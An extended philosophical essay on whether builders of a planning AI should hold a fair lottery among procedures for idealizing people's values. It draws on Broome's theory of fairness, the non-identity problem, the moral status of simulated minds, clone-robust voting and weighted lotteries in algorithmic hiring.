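Michael Otsuka argues in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012) that a merely possible person has no claim to be brought into existence, however good her life would be. He holds that only people who exist or stand a chance of existing have claims that matter morally. Mara might become someone like A's version of her if ten years in a city taught her what A assumed she would learn. But that person would still be Mara, so her claim would not be an additional one.

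Mara can have a complaint if the cities turn out badly for her and the farms would have been better. Otsuka argues in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off …* (2018) that it matters morally when someone's life goes less well than it might have. Mara's complaint compares her life with another she might have had. Broome's fairness requires a comparison between people, like the one Bryant makes between his treatment and Ann's when he complains about the kidney.

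The plan for the territory will also affect people who haven't been born. In his lecture *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), Broome imagines Sarah, who is alive 150 years from now and whose life is not very good because we let climate change go unchecked. We seem to have wronged her. But if we had cut our emissions, nearly everyone would have lived differently, and people would have met different partners or conceived their children at different times. A different sperm or egg makes a different person, so Sarah would never have been born. We couldn't have owed it to her to cut emissions, because if we had done so, she wouldn't have existed. Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous as the non-identity problem.

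Choosing between cities, farms and wilderness could have the same effect. Suppose Tomas is born in one of the cities 60 years after the draw. If the AI had built farms, his parents would probably never have met. He would have received nothing, so he has no claim that it should have built farms. He had no claim to the cities either, if Otsuka is right that nobody can claim to be brought into existence. Once he is alive he can have other claims, for example to an education, but these don't compete with the claims of the children who would have grown up on the farms. But children already conceived at the time of the draw will live under whichever plan wins, so they can have claims just as Oskar and Petra can.

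Broome regards making future lives worse, including those of Sarah's generation, as a serious moral fault, but he considers it a failure to do good rather than an injustice to anyone. Bou-Habib, in *Climate Matters for Future People*, objects that Broome's position gives too little weight to the effects of climate policies on future people. In the territory's case, both views would support rejecting a plan that would leave the soil poisoned in a century, but they disagree about how strong the reason would be and whether it would be a matter of justice. Even if Bou-Habib is right, including the procedure in a draw would be a strange way to protect Tomas's generation.

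Philosophers still disagree about whether comparisons between possible people matter. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses a case from Otsuka in which only one of two possible people will ever exist. One outcome seems better than the other. The view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off can explain why, while egalitarianism seems unable to. If a comparison with someone who never exists does matter, it could give the builders a reason to prefer one plan to another, but it would not give that person a claim to be selected.

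### Minds inside the calculation

An AI might predict what Mara would want from general knowledge about people like her, or it might simulate her brain through years of reflection. A sufficiently detailed simulation might be conscious. Carlsmith discusses very large idealizations, such as ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He also imagines a "ghost" of himself that makes copies, creates new people and builds a civilization before reporting what it values. He assumes that what the ghost does has no moral significance, but builders who ran something like this on a real computer couldn't assume that.

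If simulations can be conscious, procedure B could involve a simulated Mara spending years entirely alone, and she would have a strong claim not to be treated like that. This is a reason to run B differently or not at all, but not to give B a chance of being selected. The simulated Mara will never live in the territory, so neither a city nor a farm would benefit her. She may hope that the real Mara gets a farm, but that is an external preference and gives her no claim.

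The number of such minds depends on whether the builders hold the draw before or after running the procedures. If they draw first and run only the winning procedure, the simulated people in the other two never exist, whereas running all three first creates everyone in all three simulations. Builders who want to check the results for disasters before the draw have to run all three, so the more careful approach may create more people to whom they owe something.

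In one case, the simulated people would be rivals in Broome's sense. Suppose the builders have enough computing power to keep only one of the three simulations running, and they keep the one whose procedure wins. Then the simulated people would all need the same scarce computing power to go on living. A lottery might be a fair way to decide who gets it, but the builders could hold that lottery separately, and it should have no influence on whether Oskar lives near a clinic.

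Arbital considers a case in which the result of a procedure, not the calculation, creates the victims. Perhaps 90% of humanity would, on reflection, choose a world where it was acceptable to create and hurt artificial people. The article points out that fairness to the 90% has to be weighed against fairness to the artificial people. It proposes a veto based on the idealized values of the project's contributors. That seems better than a lottery, since people who would suffer under a plan need someone to stop it, and a chance that another plan might win gives them little protection.

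### What could the builders tell Mara?

People who lose a lottery may reasonably ask why they should accept the result. In *Good Reasons for Losers*, Spiekermann argues that the organizers should be able to tell them truthfully that the draw could easily have gone the other way, and that they would then have won.

Lotteries with the same odds can differ in whether the loser could easily have won. In one of his examples, two 50-year-olds have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. The organizers could toss a coin, or they could look up the numbers the two drew decades ago in a university lottery that decided which city each would study in. Everyone has forgotten the numbers, so the odds seem equal either way. But if the loser had drawn a different number, he would have studied elsewhere, made other friends and become a rather different man. It would therefore be misleading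 to tell him, as he is now, that he could easily have won.

A lottery based on dates of conception would be worse. If the prize goes to whoever was conceived on an even date, the loser could not have won, because a child conceived on another day would have been someone else. Likewise, the builders could never truthfully tell Tomas that he might easily have grown up on a farm.

If the draw selects A, they could give Petra a good answer. The draw could just as easily have selected B, and then Petra, exactly as she is, would have had her vegetable garden.

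This answer only partly works for Mara. If the draw had selected B, she would have moved to a farm and still been the same Mara, because a draw held a moment ago would not have had time to change her. In that sense the lottery passes Spiekermann's test. But B would have given her a farm because of what she would want after years of solitary reflection, which she hasn't done. Petra wants a farm under every procedure, whereas the Mara who would get the farm is quite different from the Mara whose wishes it would fulfill.

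Spiekermann gives an example of how a remark about who someone might have been can be disrespectful. Robert, a Republican, tells his former partner Dina, a Democratic activist, that they would have been great together without her politics, but she wouldn't be the person she is without them. It would be similarly unhelpful to tell Mara that the AI would have done what she wanted if she had been a woman who had spent years thinking alone.

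Spiekermann also holds that, for fairness, a lottery should offer its possible losers equally good reasons. His requirement concerns the person who receives the good, so strictly speaking Mara has no complaint under it. If we extend it to the person whose wishes the result fulfills, the draw treats Mara slightly worse than Petra, who gets a better explanation. Mara would then have a genuine complaint of unfairness, but the comparison would be between her and Petra, not between versions of Mara.

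It isn't clear that Mara has lost, because the draw selected A, and A's plan is what she would want if she knew more. Suppose a doctor can't tell which of two treatments would be better for a patient, tosses a coin, and the treatment goes badly. The patient would probably ask whether the doctor could have found out more and why she hadn't asked him which treatment he preferred, rather than complain that the coin was unfair. Mara could ask the builders the same things, and telling her that all three procedures had an equal chance wouldn't answer her.

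## If people have claims, what chance should each procedure get?

Suppose Oskar has a claim to the life he would have in the cities, and Petra has a claim to the life she would have on a farm. A draw between procedures A, B and C should then treat their claims in proportion to the strength of each. On Broome's theory, what matters is each person's chance of getting the good. The builders therefore have to start with the chances people should have and derive the odds for the procedures from them.

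Let *p*(A), *p*(B) and *p*(C) be the chances that the draw selects each procedure. Exactly one of them will win, so

*p*(A) + *p*(B) + *p*(C) = 1

A person's own chance, which we can call her *personal chance*, is the chance that the draw selects a procedure that favors her:

personal chance of person *i* = sum of *p*(*j*) over every procedure *j* that favors *i*

If only A favors someone, her personal chance is *p*(A). If A and B both favor her, it is *p*(A) + *p*(B). Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) use the same sum in *Fair mixing* to study groups that have to share an outcome, such as a club choosing its meeting times. Each member likes or dislikes each time, and she is better off when more of the meetings fall at times she likes.

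Suppose for now that each person a procedure favors has a claim to what its plan would bring her, and that all these claims are equally strong. Broome's rule then calls for giving each person an equal chance of getting what she has a claim to.

### Should sixty people get better odds than ten?

In the original example, A favors 60 people, B favors 30 and C favors 10, with no overlap. Each of the 60 has a personal chance of *p*(A), each of the 30 has *p*(B) and each of the 10 has *p*(C). These chances are equal only if each procedure gets one-third, regardless of the sizes of the groups.

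The procedures would also get one-third each if they were the claimants and had equal claims. So in this example, someone who believed we can owe things to methods would hold the same lottery as someone who believed we owe things only to people.

Broome reached a similar conclusion about rescues. As Lazenby (2014) explains in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, a coin toss between saving five people and saving one gives the one the same chance as each of the five. Frances Kamm had argued that three ways of choosing in such cases were fair. Broome rejected her arguments for all three and held that only the coin toss is fair.

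One of Kamm's proposals is to give each group a chance in proportion to its size, so the five would have a 5/6 chance and the one a 1/6 chance. In Jens Timmermann's version, which gives the same odds, the rescuer spins a wheel with everyone's name on it, saves the person whose name comes up, and then saves anyone else she can reach on the same trip. The builders could similarly draw one name from the hundred and follow the procedure that favors that person. A would then have a 60% chance, B 30% and C 10%.

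| How the builders choose | Chance for each of the 60 | Chance for each of the 30 | Chance for each of the 10 | Average number favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |
| Odds in proportion to numbers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46 |
| A without a draw | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 |

The 46 in the second row is 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 10. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, suggest dividing such averages by the largest number of people anyone could save at once, which here gives 0.56, 0.77 and 1. They call this a measure of *absolute* fairness, meaning how many claims we satisfy. *Comparative* fairness concerns how we treat people relative to each other. Broome would use "fairness" only for the comparative kind, but he also thinks claims ought to be satisfied, so he has a reason to care about the average number favored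 as well as the chances.

Defenders of proportional odds think these odds are comparatively fair too. Tank and colleagues hold that people with equal claims should have an equal positive influence on which group wins. When the builders draw a name, each of the hundred adds one percentage point to the chance of the procedure that favors her. With equal odds, one of the 60 could leave the territory and A's chance would still be one-third. Aziz and colleagues raise this problem for what they call the egalitarian rule, which makes the smallest personal chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If someone else in the club has exactly your preferences, the rule produces the same result whether or not you take part.

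This is a good objection to a voting system, because voters want their votes to count. But having influence over a choice is different from benefiting from it. With proportional odds, each of the 60 is six times as likely as each of the 10 to get a life that suits her, although their claims are equally strong. Aziz and colleagues think ignoring numbers makes sense when a club has to provide its members with important training, but not when a city is deciding which public projects to fund. A plan that determines how far Oskar lives from a clinic seems closer to the training case, at least if we are asking what the builders owe him.

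Proportional odds may still be a sensible compromise between fairness and total benefit. Broome goes further in the rescue case, where he thinks we should save the five without tossing the coin. In the territory, following A outright would favor about 27 more people than equal odds would on average. Under his theory, the builders would have to judge whether this gain outweighs the unfairness to the other 40.

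### Batman's form

In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley (2009) denies that fairness gives us any reason to hold either kind of lottery. In his main example, the Joker has three hostages and is about to divide them at random into a pair and a single person. Batman must choose whether the Joker spares the larger group or the smaller one. If he chooses the larger group, each hostage has a two-thirds chance of surviving. Tossing a coin would reduce this to one-half, and spinning a wheel weighted by group size would reduce it to 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or five-ninths. All three hostages therefore want him to choose the larger group.

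The Joker divides the hostages, and Carol ends up alone. Then he loses the form and asks Batman to fill out another. Bradley thinks it would be absurd for Batman to change his answer, because Batman knew at noon that somebody would end up alone. Carol was unlucky, but Batman hasn't mistreated her.

The same reasoning applies to the hundred people if none of them knows which group she is in. Each would have a 60% chance of being favored if the builders followed A, a 46% chance with proportional odds and a 33% chance with equal odds. The builders could put people in roughly this position by promising, before they run any procedure, to follow whichever one turns out to favor the most people.

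The promise would be less attractive to someone who can guess which group she will be in. A woman in a small religious community may know that few people share her values and that she is likely to be one of the 10. Unlike Carol, she never had a reason to want the larger group to win. Bradley doesn't think it matters how people came to be in their groups. He imagines people whose canoes drift by chance to a crowded island or a nearly empty one, and he sees no reason to treat them differently from people whom a villain put there. But he accepts that lotteries might be right in some special class of cases if their defenders could explain what makes it special. Cases with a lasting minority are a plausible candidate, because its members never had the same chance as everyone else of being in the larger group.

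### Entering the same procedure twice

Suppose someone makes a copy of A that differs only in a trivial setting, such as the order in which it reads its data. The two versions, A1 and A2, favor the same 60 people. If the builders give each procedure equal odds, A1, A2, B and C get 1/4 each. Each of the 60 then has a personal chance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, up from 1/3, while everyone else's chance falls to 1/4. With eight versions of A, each of the 60 would have a chance of 8/10.

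Equal personal chances prevent this. They require

*p*(A1) + *p*(A2) = *p*(B) = *p*(C) = 1/3

The builders can split A's third between its two versions however they like, because the split doesn't affect anyone's chance. Copying a procedure would create a new claim if procedures themselves had claims, but not if the claims belong to people.

Odds in proportion to numbers can also go wrong by counting people twice. If the builders weight each procedure by the number of people it favors, the weights are 60, 60, 30 and 10, and the two versions of A together get a 120/160, or 75%, chance. If the builders draw a person's name first, the chance stays at 60%.

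This matters even if nobody cheats. Three options at each of three steps gave 27 possible procedures. If 18 of them happened to favor the same group of people, an equal draw among all 27 would have a two-thirds chance of favoring that group, whether it had 60 members or six.

Voting theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding a near-duplicate of an option doesn't change the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a standard way of training AI on human preferences lacks a similar property. People choose between pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to score each answer. The standard algorithm ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win, so adding copies can change the ranking. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y. If we add a slightly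 worse copy of Y, and everyone prefers the original to the copy, X wins 60% of comparisons against each of them. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against its copy, which averages 70%, so Y moves ahead of X.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble other answers. In a test where language models judged answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the scores much less under their method than under the standard one. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) adds that people can easily copy whole AI models and make small changes to them. A near-copy of a value-idealization procedure would be just as easy to make, for instance by changing ten years of simulated reflection to eleven.

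A draw between procedures should group them by which people they favor, not by how they work. Two very different methods that favor the same 60 people should share a one-third chance between them.

Equal personal chances have their own weakness, because a long list of narrow procedures can make everyone's chance tiny. Tank and colleagues describe a rescue in which we can save either a group of 500 people or one of 500 separate pairs. Odds in proportion to numbers give the large group a one-third chance and save about 168 people on average. Equal personal chances would give each group a 1/501 chance and save about three. Everyone would have the same chance of rescue, but nearly everyone would be left behind. The tests that decide which procedures enter the draw could therefore matter more than how the odds are set.

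### When procedures favor some of the same people

A near-copy will often favor slightly different people from the original, so the groups will overlap. In the simplest case of this kind, there are three people. A favors Xenia, A and B both favor Yusuf, and C favors Zoe. Their personal chances are

- Xenia: *p*(A)
- Yusuf: *p*(A) + *p*(B)
- Zoe: *p*(C)

Xenia's chance equals Yusuf's only if *p*(B) is zero. A and C then each have a one-half chance of being chosen, and each person has a one-half chance of getting a procedure that suits them. If the builders instead gave each procedure a one-third chance, Yusuf would have a two-thirds chance and everyone else would have one-third, only because two procedures happened to suit him.

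A fair lottery can exclude B, even though B has passed every reasonable test, because A favors everyone B favors, and Xenia as well. Nobody needs B in order to have a chance. Excluding B would be unfair if B had a claim of its own.

Yusuf has an incentive to lie, as Aziz and colleagues show with an example of the same structure. If he pretends that A wouldn't suit him, each procedure seems to favor a different person, and the builders give each procedure a one-third chance. His real chance is then ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔ instead of one-half, because A's result would also suit him. Xenia and Zoe each drop to one-third. A club can discourage this by keeping members out of meetings they said they couldn't attend, but the builders couldn't realistically keep Yusuf out of the cities.

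A different rule can remove this incentive, but it must give up another desirable property. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong that no rule can do all of the following: give each of *n* people a chance of at least 1/*n*, never reward lying, and never miss an opportunity to improve someone's chance without making anyone else worse off. Aziz and colleagues describe two rules that do the first two but sometimes fail the third. An AI that predicted people's values instead of asking about them would be harder to deceive, although people might still try to influence its evidence.

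When groups overlap, giving everyone an equal chance can greatly reduce the number of people favored. *Constrained Fairness in Distribution* (Hausman 2022) discusses Gerard Vong's example of 1,000 people. Applied to procedures, D favors people 1 to 500, E favors people 501 to 1,000, and F favors people 2 to 999. Person 1 has a chance of *p*(D), while person 2 has *p*(D) + *p*(F), so equal chances require *p*(F) to be zero. D and E then get one-half each, and the draw favors 500 people. F would have favored 998, so the builders would be giving it up for the sake of persons 1 and 1,000.

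Vong (2020) argues in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* that overlapping groups make equal chances either impossible or implausible, so anyone who believes in lotteries has to accept weighted ones. In his own lottery, everyone starts with an equal share of influence. A person who belongs to only one group gives it her whole share, while a person who belongs to several divides hers among them, giving more to a group if more of its members also belong to groups that leave her out. In the example, F's chance is over 95%, so the two people outside F have very little chance.

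Hausman doubts that any single formula can balance the two kinds of fairness. If the good were a lifesaving drug, he would give it to the 998 without a lottery. If it were a seat at a presidential inauguration, equal treatment might matter more. He recommends working out what is comparatively fairest and what satisfies the most claims, then deciding between them based on what is at stake. This fits well with Broome's theory, which also separates comparative fairness from the satisfaction of claims.

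Hausman also objects that the odds in Vong's lottery can depend on groups that should never win. Odds proportional to the number of people each procedure favors have the same fault. Suppose one procedure favors Ann, Bill and Chuck, and another favors Chuck and Diane. Weights of 3 and 2 give the first procedure a chance of 3/5. Now add two procedures, one that favors only Ann and Bill and one that favors only Bill and Chuck. Choosing either would be pointless because the first procedure favors the same people and one more. Their chances therefore go to the first procedure. The weights are now 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the first procedure's chance rises to (3 + 2 + 2)/9, or 7/9. Diane's chance falls from 2/5 to 2/9 because of two options that nobody should choose. Under the egalitarian rule, her chance is one-half whether or not those options are included.

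### When no draw can make the chances equal

Suppose instead that there are only two procedures. A favors Xenia and Yusuf, and B favors Yusuf and Zoe. Xenia's chance is *p*(A) and Zoe's is *p*(B), while Yusuf's is *p*(A) + *p*(B), which is always 1. Xenia's and Zoe's chances also add up to 1, so they can't both match his. The only way to give all three equal chances is to follow neither procedure and withhold the good from everyone.

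A draw comes closest to giving people equal chances when A and B get one-half each. Xenia and Zoe then have a 50% chance of getting what they want, and Yusuf is certain to get what he wants. Hausman suggests measuring closeness either by how little the chances vary or by how large the smallest chance is. Both measures lead to equal odds for A and B here.

The two measures can disagree. In Hausman's example, Chuck is certain to be favored whichever procedure wins. If the first procedure has a chance of *p*, Ann and Bill each have *p* and Diane has 1 − *p*. The smallest chance is largest when *p* is one-half. But the four chances vary least when *p* is 6/11, because raising Ann's and Bill's chances brings them closer to Chuck's. Hausman points out that Chuck's chance is arguably irrelevant, since he will get the good anyway. That seems right, because nobody else has to lose for Chuck to get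 what he has a claim to, so the draw only has to be fair between the other three. The same is true of Yusuf.

The same may be true of Mara. Each procedure favors the version of her that it would produce, so the formula gives her a personal chance of *p*(A) + *p*(B) + *p*(C) = 1. If we accept this way of counting, she has no effect on the odds. If we decide instead that she has one real interest, say in living on a farm, she joins B's 30 supporters, and equal personal chances still give each procedure one-third.

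Someone given too small a chance may have a complaint even if she wins. Suppose the builders give A a 40% chance and B a 60% chance. Vong (2017), in *Measuring a Neglected Type of Lottery Unfairness*, considers how to measure the unfairness to someone like Xenia, who has a 40% chance when 50% would have been fairest. This is a different question from whether the draw treats her worse than Yusuf, whose certainty does not make her worse off.

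### When some claims are stronger

Suppose again that the three groups don't overlap, but that everyone A favors has a claim of strength 2, while everyone B or C favors has a claim of strength 1. Proportional satisfaction requires each person's chance to equal the strength of her claim multiplied by a number *k* that is the same for everyone. So *p*(A) = 2*k* and *p*(B) = *p*(C) = *k*. The three chances must add up to 1, so 4*k* = 1 and *k* is one-quarter. A gets one-half, and B and C get one-quarter each.

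As before, the number of people in each group doesn't matter. If the builders instead added up the strengths within each group, A's total would be 60 × 2 = 120, B's would be 30 and C's would be 10, so A would have a 75% chance. That would satisfy more claims on average, but each of the 60 people in A would have 12 times the chance of each of the 10 in C, although their claims are only twice as strong.

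The calculation is harder when people in the same group have claims of different strengths. Suppose A favors Oskar, whose claim has a strength of 4, and a healthy neighbor, whose claim has a strength of 1. B favors only Petra, whose claim also has a strength of 1. Oskar should have four times Petra's chance, which would give A 4/5 and B 1/5. But then the neighbor also has four times Petra's chance, although his claim is no stronger than hers. If the builders treat Petra and the neighbor equally, A and B get 1/2 each, and Oskar's greater need does not increase his chance.

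The first option seems better. The neighbor is lucky to want the same plan as Oskar, who needs dialysis, but that doesn't lower Petra's chance. Her chance is 1/5 because of Oskar, and it would still be 1/5 if the neighbor moved away.

Kamm's view of minor benefits supports this treatment of the neighbor. She imagines a rescuer who can either save one person, or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks that taking away the first person's 50% chance for the sake of a sore throat would show too little concern for that person. If the third person stood to lose an arm or a leg, Kamm would weight the lottery. Bradley disagrees about the sore throat. He argues that if three hostages all had sore throats and didn't know which position each would be in, they would all want Batman to choose the option that includes the cure. That is a reason to think the cure makes the option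 better for the hostages in advance, but Broome could accept this and still deny that it makes the choice fairer.

Lazenby would give lotteries a smaller role when claims are unequal. He argues that fairness in people's chances should matter only when the outcomes are equally fair in what people receive. If leaving the stronger claims unmet is less fair, the builders should presumably follow A without a draw when the strengths are 2, 1 and 1. But then they should also follow A without a draw when the strengths are 1.01, 1 and 1, which is as hard to accept as it was on Hooker's view.

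The builders could not measure the strength of claims that precisely anyway. Suppose they know only that the claims of A's supporters are between 1.5 and 3 times as strong as the others. A's fair chance then lies between 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, and 3/5, or 60%. That leaves the builders some room for error. On Lazenby's view, a small mistake about which of two nearly equal claims is stronger could change a person's chance from 1 to 0.

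## If people have claims, is a lottery the way to honor them?

The odds matter only if the builders ought to hold a lottery. On Broome's theory, a lottery is for goods that people can't share, such as a kidney. In the territory example, the AI can by stipulation follow only one of procedures A, B and C. The builders of a real AI would have to check whether it could follow more than one.

Vredenburgh counts a good as practically indivisible if nobody can divide it, or if dividing it would be more trouble than it is worth. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, points out that people can sometimes take turns with a good they can't divide. Two drivers can use one parking space on alternate days, but it wouldn't be sensible for two children to swap schools every other week.

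An AI's guidance is like the parking space in some ways. One AI could plan the north of the territory by procedure A and the south by procedure B, or follow A on housing and C on forests. But it couldn't both dam a river to supply the cities and leave it wild.

### Could each procedure get part of the land?

Suppose the land divides easily and everyone has an equal claim to a plot. Broome's rule then gives each of the hundred people 1% of it, so cities cover 60%, farms 30% and wild land 10%. Drawing a name from the hundred gave the procedures the same percentages as odds, so the 60 people who favored cities had six times the chance of getting their way as the 10 who favored wild land. Dividing the land leaves nobody better off than anyone else, because each person gets a plot of the same size.

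Other goods, unlike plots, can be shared. All 10 people who want wilderness can walk in the same forest, and they may care mainly about its size. If it covers 10% of the territory, each of them gets a tenth of what C would have given her. If the benefits of cities also depend on their total area, each of the 60 gets six-tenths of what A would have given her. To satisfy everyone equally, the builders would have to give each plan a third of the land.

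Dividing the land would give everyone a third of what she wants for certain, whereas an equal draw would give her a one-third chance of all of it. If benefits are proportional to area, both methods do the same good on average, but division is fairer because the outcomes are equal too. Division looks better still if the first part of a plan brings most of the benefit, as one small city with a dialysis clinic would for Oskar. The draw looks better if a plan has to be large to work at all. For example, a third of a wilderness might be too small for wolves.

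### When shares cancel out

Sometimes equal shares achieve nothing, as when Jane splits her donations between fertility treatment and contraception. An AI could similarly waste its work by draining a marsh for B's farms and then flooding it again for C's wilderness. The 30 and the 10 would be treated equally only in that neither group would get anything.

Sometimes sharing is even worse than doing nothing. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You have enough bricks to block one shaft fully, which would save the animals in it and drown the others. If you partly block both, debris makes the flood deadlier and all the animals die. If you block neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. You are torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts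 for less (suppose a quarter as much).

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

(Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8 for blocking neither, which doesn't match their numbers of animals.)

A coin toss between the two shafts has an average value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is better on both views, although it is not the first choice of either. So splitting the bricks is the worst option here, tossing a coin is better, and the compromise of blocking neither shaft is better still.

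### A plan that is nobody's favorite

The builders might find a similar compromise for the territory. Suppose each person scores her favorite plan at 10 and the other two at 0, so an equal draw is worth about 3.3 to her on average. Someone then proposes small towns with gardens, surrounded by woods, which everyone scores at 6. This plan is better for each person than the draw, and it gives them all the same outcome. On Broome's theory, the builders would have no reason to draw lots.

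If everyone scored the towns at 3, the draw would do slightly more good on average but leave most people with nothing. The builders would have to decide whether an average gain of 0.3 was worth that inequality, and it probably wouldn't be.

Finding a compromise still requires a rule for combining what the groups want, and the procedures already differ on that rule. One rule might lead to a plan that the 60, the 30 and the 10 score at 7, 6 and 5, and another to a plan they score at 5, 6 and 7. The builders could draw lots between these two plans, and the result would change nobody's score by more than 2 points, compared with 10 in the original draw.

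### Should the builders follow no procedure?

If no division or compromise works, the builders could withhold the good from everyone. Saunders considers this a gratuitous waste for most goods, but he makes an exception for some goods that matter mainly because other people lack them. If there are only enough running shoes for half the runners in a race, it seems fair to make everyone run barefoot.

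Control of a powerful AI may be partly like the shoes. If A's plan gave the 60 lasting political power over the other 40, and B's and C's plans did the same for their own supporters, each group might prefer that nobody had such power. A clinic is different because Oskar's treatment keeps its value when other patients get theirs.

Switching off the AI also differs from wasting a kidney. Ann and Bryant are equally badly off if the kidney goes to waste, but the territory won't stay empty if the AI does nothing. If, for example, farmers already own most of it, the 30 would get much of what they want without any procedure, and the builders would have favored them while appearing to favor nobody.

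Waiting can make sense for other reasons. A kidney has to be used quickly, but the builders can wait and might find a better compromise next year, though Oskar would still be far from a clinic in the meantime.

### Can fair chances make up for an unfair outcome?

Broome thinks the fairness of a lottery can make up for some unfairness in what people receive. Lazenby disagrees because he thinks fair outcomes take strict priority, so fair chances matter only when the possible outcomes are equally fair.

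He accepts that chances matter. On his view, a person whose claim has entered a lottery has received a sort of satisfaction, even if she loses. This helps explain why, when goods become available one after another, someone who has already had a chance may have to wait while another person gets a chance. The philosopher David Wasserman holds that lotteries only express people's equal status, but Lazenby thinks this can't explain why earlier chances count.

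Lazenby also corrects a detail in Broome's account of the drawbacks of lotteries. Broome wrote that a lottery will generally give the good to someone who doesn't have the strongest claim, but in a weighted lottery between two people, the stronger claimant is always more likely to win. Broome's statement can be true of larger groups. For example, if three people's claims have strengths of 4, 3 and 3, the strongest claimant has only a 40% chance.

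Under Lazenby's ranking, the territory's builders should look for the fairest outcome before they think about odds. If the small towns treat people more equally than A, B or C would, no draw can be fairer, even one with equal odds. This seems right, and Broome could agree with it in this case.

Strict priority is harder to accept if A, B and C are the only options, because the builders must then say which of three unequal outcomes is fairest. They might count the pairs of people who end up unequal. When a rescuer must save either five people or one, there are five such pairs either way, so the outcomes tie and she can toss a coin. In the territory, A would leave 60 × 40 = 2,400 unequal pairs, B 30 × 70 = 2,100, and C 10 × 90 = 900. C would be fairest because it is closest to giving nobody anything. If the builders instead counted the people who miss out, A would be fairest, because only 40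 would. Neither count produces a tie, so chances would never matter. It seems wrong for so much to depend on the choice of measure, and Broome's view that we have to weigh outcomes against chances avoids this.

### Lotteries for jobs and training

A few writers have applied Broome's theory to decisions that computers make or inform. Sune Holm proposed using it to think about fair machine learning. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro argues that Holm's version fails and tries to rescue the proposal. The work on who should receive scarce goods is more relevant to a lottery.

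Employers often use an algorithm to rank applicants and then interview those at the top. This practice breaks two conditions that Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) draw from Broome: stronger claims should bring better chances, and they shouldn't completely override weaker ones. Jain and colleagues propose a lottery that fills places one at a time, with each remaining person's chance proportional to the strength of their claim. They would not use lotteries in criminal trials, because a defendant's claim to a correct verdict doesn't compete with anyone else's.

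They were especially interested in people whom every decision-maker turns down. They simulated several decision-makers who had places for some of the same people and slightly different estimates of how strong those people's claims were. Far fewer people were turned down by all of them when the decision-makers used weighted lotteries than when they took the people with the strongest claims. To see why, suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all choose the same top quarter, the other 75% are rejected by all five. If the applicants have equal claims and each employer picks at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24%.

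A full lottery sometimes passes over people who would clearly benefit most, so Jain and colleagues also tested a partial one. Suppose 1,000 people want 250 places. The 125 with the strongest claims get places without a draw, and the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125. In simulations where most claims were of middling strength, this lowered the expected value of the selection by about 2%. When there were more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom they all rejected fell by more than 20%.

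Their test on real data used Swiss records from 2003 covering 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. They assumed that people who would stay unemployed for at least a year had a claim to job-search help and training, and they used three kinds of model to predict who those people were. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, they were right 63.3% of the time on average, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8%.

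In another version, they trained 11 models on samples of the data. Anyone all 11 selected got a place, and a lottery assigned the remaining places, with each person's chance depending on how many models had selected her. For one kind of model, the lottery assigned 32% of the places and lowered the success rate only from 64.3% to 64.1%. This version is the closest to the proposed draw, because it gives people chances when the methods disagree. It has the same weakness as giving each procedure equal odds, since adding near-copies of one model would improve the chances of everyone that model selects.

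### Is it worse if everyone rejects you?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, trace the worry about employers all using the same algorithm to Creel, Hellman and others. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong is the systematic exclusion rather than the arbitrariness. Being shut out everywhere for a sensible reason could be just as damaging, although the employers could then offer some defense.

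Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm needn't leave more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, 10 people are left jobless whether or not the firms rank them the same way, because the applicant who comes second at the first firm can get the job at the next. Jain and colleagues' figures don't contradict this, because one person can get several interviews but usually takes only one full-time job. A lottery can spread interviews over more people without increasing the number of jobs.

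Using different algorithms doesn't guarantee that people take turns, either. In one of Hedden and Raghavan's examples, two firms rank three applicants in opposite orders. Each firm hires its favorite, so the applicant they both rank second gets no job. The next year, both firms reverse their rankings, and the same two people get jobs again.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness requires weighted lotteries, and say that Broome gives no real argument for them. They add that even if he is right, a lottery with the wrong odds can be further from the ideal than no lottery. If two people should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the good to the first person outright is closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

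This is a useful warning against giving A, B and C a third each because the strength of people's claims is hard to measure. Suppose the claims of the 60 were so strong that the right odds were 80%, 10% and 10%. Following A without a draw would make its chance 20 percentage points too high, while equal odds would make it about 47 points too low. But the original example assumed equal claims, and in that case equal odds are right.

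### Should the strongest claim always win?

Vredenburgh accepts some of the thresholds that institutions use. For example, a university can set entry requirements that separate people with a claim to a place from people without one, and then draw lots with equal odds among those who qualify. Under the proposal for the territory, the builders would also test first and then draw from what passed, but they would be testing procedures, and the claims belong to people.

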